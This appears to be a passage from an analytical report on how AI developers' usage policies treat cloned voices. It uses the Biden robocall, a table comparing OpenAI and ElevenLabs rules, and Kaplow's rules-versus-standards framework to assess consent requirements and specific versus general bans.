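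Consent matters more for cloned voices than for generated text. A company can generate a politician's opinions in writing from her published words alone, but to clone her voice it normally needs a recording of her. People also tend to regard their voice as part of themselves, more than their prose style. A rule written for text can omit consent without much consequence, because most of the harm comes from false attribution, but a voice rule that omits it fails to address the objection many speakers care about most.

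### When a fraud ban seemed enough

Developers may have thought they already prohibited the harmful uses of cloned voices. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions in Klyman's survey concerned potentially illegal content, including fraud and scams. Those bans covered much of what worried security researchers. Recorded Future (2023), a company that studies computer security threats, found criminals discussing voice cloning in connection with executive impersonation, callback scams and phishing by phone. All of these are fraud, so a developer that had banned fraud could close the account of someone who attempted them without adding a new clause.

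Other uses were already harder to classify. The 2023 clip of Emma Watson's cloned voice reading from *Mein Kampf* wasn't used to defraud anyone and contained no factual claim that a misinformation rule could easily address. The later recording of the Maryland school principal was deceptive, but its maker apparently wanted to damage one man's reputation. A reviewer could have acted under a rule on harassment or harm, but would have had to choose between several rules that only partly fitted.

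OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most", which gave the company reason to doubt any list of expected harms. This could support either more specific rules, because the existing ones had missed things, or broad bans on fraud and deception, because they still apply when the next misuse looks different. A developer that chose broad bans for this reason would have left cloned voices out of its list on purpose.

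The belief that general bans were enough therefore explains more than oversight does. It fits the large developers especially well, since they all had a rule that Kramer's call would have broken. It fits less well with their later decisions to name voices or synthetic media, unless they had found general bans hard to apply. None of them said so when announcing their revisions.

### A feature that people paid for

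Speech companies had a commercial reason to avoid strict rules, because they sold cloning. Recorded Future described ElevenLabs as one of the most accessible and popular cloning platforms, and noted that users paid extra to upload voice samples. By the week of the robocall, investors had valued the company at $1.1 billion, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Klyman suggests a similar motive among model developers generally, some of which may publish no usage policy because their business customers' lawyers would recommend a model without restrictions.

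This explains almost none of the omissions, though, because the companies that sold cloning were the ones most likely to mention voices and consent. Microsoft sold custom voices under the strictest early rules, and ElevenLabs' earlier terms had an entry on deceptive voice clones. The general-purpose developers, whose lists left voices out, mostly had no cloning service to protect. OpenAI had built one but had not released it to the public.

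The commercial motive is a much more plausible explanation for weak checks. A company loses very few sales by adding a sentence that requires the speaker's permission, because it doesn't deter honest customers and dishonest ones tick the box anyway. Requiring a recording of the speaker's consent loses some customers, including a few with good reasons for not having one, such as a family working from old tapes. ElevenLabs included the sentence but did not require a recording for its instant clones.

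### Four wordings applied to four acts

Naming voices in a policy is useful only if it changes whether some uses are allowed. The table shows how three versions of OpenAI's policy and ElevenLabs' current rules apply to four uses of a synthetic voice. It doesn't account for whether the company offered a suitable product at the time, since nobody outside OpenAI's small test could have used the company's software to clone Biden's voice in 2024.

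ElevenLabs' column combines its 2026 contract and the policy of the same date with its 2024 election bans, assuming those bans still apply. Under the contract, users may only share voices they have authority to share. In *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), the company prohibited using its tools to "mimic the voices of political candidates and elected government officials".

| Act | OpenAI, February 2023 | OpenAI, January 2024 | OpenAI, October 2025 | ElevenLabs, October 2026 |
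|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Biden robocall | Banned as deceptive activity | Banned as impersonation | Banned under several clauses | Banned under several clauses |
| A labelled parody of a candidate | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if the label prevents confusion | Probably banned |
| A patient's voice, rebuilt with her consent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Usually allowed |
| A voice made from a description that happens to match a real person | Unclear | Probably allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed |

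All four wordings prohibit the robocall, so the changes mainly added grounds for the same decision. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, like its 2026 revision, prohibits impersonation, election interference, and "demobilization activities", which seems to mean discouraging people from voting or taking part in politics. Kramer's script would break that last rule even if an unknown actor had read it in her own voice.

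The parody is more contentious. A comedian might clone a candidate's voice, make it sing about her tax returns, and label the clip as parody. OpenAI's 2023 rule on simulated people allowed clips with that label, though the separate ban on campaigning would apply if the song asked people to vote for her opponent. The 2024 wording probably allowed the clip too, because it deceives nobody and the comedian may have a legal right to make it.

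Under the 2025 wording, the outcome depends on whether the clip "could confuse authenticity". A label in the caption is lost when somebody downloads the audio and posts it elsewhere. OpenAI could argue that the confusion was foreseeable, and the comedian could answer that someone else removed the label. The clause doesn't specify how likely the confusion has to be or who is responsible for it. The comedian would be safer if she announced the parody in the recording itself.

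ElevenLabs' ban on mimicking candidates has no condition about deception, at least in the company's announcement, so a label doesn't help. The comedian probably doesn't have the candidate's permission to share her voice either. In January 2024, the company's website had allowed clear parodies of politicians. ElevenLabs might be lenient, since it promises to consider the purpose and circumstances of a possible violation, but the comedian would be relying on its discretion.

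All four wordings accept the patient's consent, but under ElevenLabs' rules it may not be enough. Its policy requires prior written approval for government bodies, including organisations that a government partly owns or controls and that perform public functions. This probably covers a public hospital, so her doctors would need ElevenLabs' approval as well as her consent. If the patient were a member of parliament, ElevenLabs' ban on mimicking elected officials would exclude her, as would Microsoft's ban on politicians' voices. Because these bans have no exceptions, the developers would have to rely on their staff to recognise that excluding her makes no sense.

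The voice made from a description is the hardest to judge. ElevenLabs' rule about authority applies to voices that users share, and here the user shares only a description. OpenAI's 2024 clause probably doesn't apply unless the user passes the voice off as the real person's. The 2023 rule is less clear. If only the result counts, a product might "simulate" somebody its maker had never heard of.

But a rule that counted only the result would prohibit nearly every synthetic voice. Suppose that a fraction q of a population of N people sound enough like a given voice to be mistaken for it. The expected number of matches is

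N × q

If only one person in a million could pass for the voice, a country of 300 million would still contain about 300 such people, and no company could find them all and get their consent. One in a million is an invented figure, but the same problem would arise with any realistic fraction.

This is why the October 2025 cell is disputed. The clause covers using "someone's likeness", including their voice, and doesn't mention intent. A narrow reading would require some connection to a particular person, such as the user knowing about the resemblance or the audience recognising that person. Under a broad reading, any confusing resemblance is enough. The narrow reading seems better, because the broad one would make the clause impossible to obey.

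Even under the narrow reading, the answer can change later. If a radio presenter complains that a shop's telephone assistant sounds just like her, and listeners agree, the shop can no longer claim to be unaware of the resemblance. Continuing to use the voice then starts to look like using her likeness without consent. The shop did nothing wrong when it wrote the description, but it may have to choose another voice.

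OpenAI's newer terms for this feature also address deliberate imitation. OpenAI requires customers of its developer services to follow its documentation, so the guide's instruction not to imitate a named person seems to be binding, even though it looks like practical advice. A user who types in a presenter's name violates that instruction, but the shop that ended up with her voice by accident followed it.

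### Specific rules and general standards

Most of these disputes come from choosing how much to decide in advance, a choice legislators also face. A speed limit is a rule, because the driver knows the number before setting out. A duty to drive safely is a standard, and a court may have to decide later what it required on a wet night. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

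The better choice therefore depends on how often the situation arises. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, d the amount the rule saves each time somebody has to apply it, and n the number of times that happens. Counting only these costs, the rule is worth writing when

n × d > W

If drafting and testing a voice clause takes a company 200 hours more than relying on its general ban on deception, and the clause saves half an hour per case, the company recovers that time after 400 cases. A text developer that expects two complaints a year about cloned voices has no reason to write one. A cloning service could reach 400 cases quickly, because every customer who uploads a voice has to find out what the company allows.

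Kaplow's argument fits the history fairly well. Every customer of Microsoft's custom voice service copied somebody's voice, so a detailed consent rule was useful from the first sale. For a company that sold text generation, cloned voices were a rare problem, and a general ban was a sensible response. Once a few seconds of speech were enough to make a clone, cases became more common and a specific rule became more useful. This doesn't prove that any developer reasoned this way, but it suggests that leaving voices out in 2022 wasn't necessarily careless.

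A company could also review each project instead of writing either kind of rule. Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* required every developer to describe its intended use and get Cohere's approval. With this kind of review, the written list can be short, because the reviewer can reject a bad idea that nobody anticipated. OpenAI ended its own advance reviews in late 2022, and in February 2023 it published "more specific guidance" on activities it disallowed in high-risk industries. OpenAI didn't connect these changes, but a company that stops reviewing projects in advance needs to put more in its written rules.

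Users can more easily tell what a specific rule requires. An audiobook publisher who reads that she needs the speaker's consent knows to ask the actor, and won't assume that a label on the cover is enough. Kaplow expects people to follow a command more closely when they can easily find out what it means for them, and a usage policy has few other ways to influence people the company isn't watching.

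Reviewers benefit too. Two moderators deciding whether a clip is "harmful" may well disagree, and the outcome then depends on who handles the complaint. They are more likely to agree on whether the user has the speaker's permission, if the company can check. Consistent decisions are also easier to defend on appeal.

But specific rules can be too broad. Klyman gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 licence, which prohibited uses related to heavy machinery that presented a risk of death or injury. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands could plausibly have broken the licence, however careful the company was. Specific rules can also be too narrow, as when a service bans artists' names from prompts and users describe the artists instead.

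OpenAI's 2025 clause names voices but is still a standard in Kaplow's sense, because somebody has to decide afterwards whether a particular use could confuse people. ElevenLabs' ban on mimicking candidates is closer to a rule, since it settles nearly everything in advance. Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides its content, so neither a clause's length nor its number of examples determines whether it is a rule.

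Both companies still rely on general wording to cover acts that nobody foresaw. ElevenLabs has its open-ended list, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". Such provisions are probably unavoidable for products that change every few months. But a user who loses an account under one of them has had very little warning, and a speaker who wants to complain can't tell whether the provision protects her.

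Unlike the lawmaker in Kaplow's analysis, a developer pays to write the rule while users and speakers bear much of the burden of a vague standard. The publisher pays a lawyer to interpret it, and the actor spends her evenings arguing with a complaints department. The developer therefore has less reason to write a clear rule than it would if it bore the whole burden itself. This may be why public pressure after an election scandal can matter even when the old policy technically covered everything.

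### Whether a voice clause would have stopped the robocall

A voice clause probably wouldn't have stopped the robocall. ElevenLabs' earlier terms almost certainly prohibited the recording already, and Carpenter made it anyway. Adding the word "voice" to the policies of OpenAI, Google or Meta would have made even less difference, since he used none of their products to clone the voice.

A ban on candidates' voices that applied even with permission, like Microsoft's of 2021, had a better chance of stopping Carpenter. If he really believed that Kramer worked for Biden, he may have thought that he had permission, and such a ban would have removed that excuse. But he would still have had to read the rule and care about it, which is a lot to expect for such a quick job.

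A technical block would have been harder to ignore. ElevenLabs now blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, vets customers when they sign up, and requires verification for its professional cloning tool. If such a block had recognised Biden's voice, it would have stopped Carpenter from making the recording. But reporters got around the company's early block on that voice, and Carpenter might have tried to do the same.

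If one company had refused Kramer on Saturday morning, he would still have had more than a day to find another service, or even hire a human impressionist, before the calls went out. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May on a non-profit's test of six popular, publicly accessible cloning tools, in which researchers tried to copy the voices of eight politicians, including Biden. A block at one company would have prevented the call only if it worked and Kramer then gave up.

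When a fake is blatant and public, almost any policy wording is enough to justify a ban. ElevenLabs didn't need a voice clause to justify banning Carpenter's account, since Biden's lack of consent was reason enough. OpenAI had likewise closed the account behind the Dean Phillips chatbot under a general policy that didn't mention voices.

Clearer wording helps more when the user has a plausible defence. An advertiser might clone a local newsreader's voice without her permission, but label the audio as cloned and cause no financial loss. If the company closes his account, it will have to explain which rule he broke, and he may not have broken a ban on deceptive impersonation. If the rule requires consent, the company can point to the missing permission, and so can the newsreader when she complains.

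A consent recording would still have been the most promising measure against the robocall. Any excuse Kramer gave for not getting one from the president would have been a strong hint to Carpenter that the campaign knew nothing about the job.
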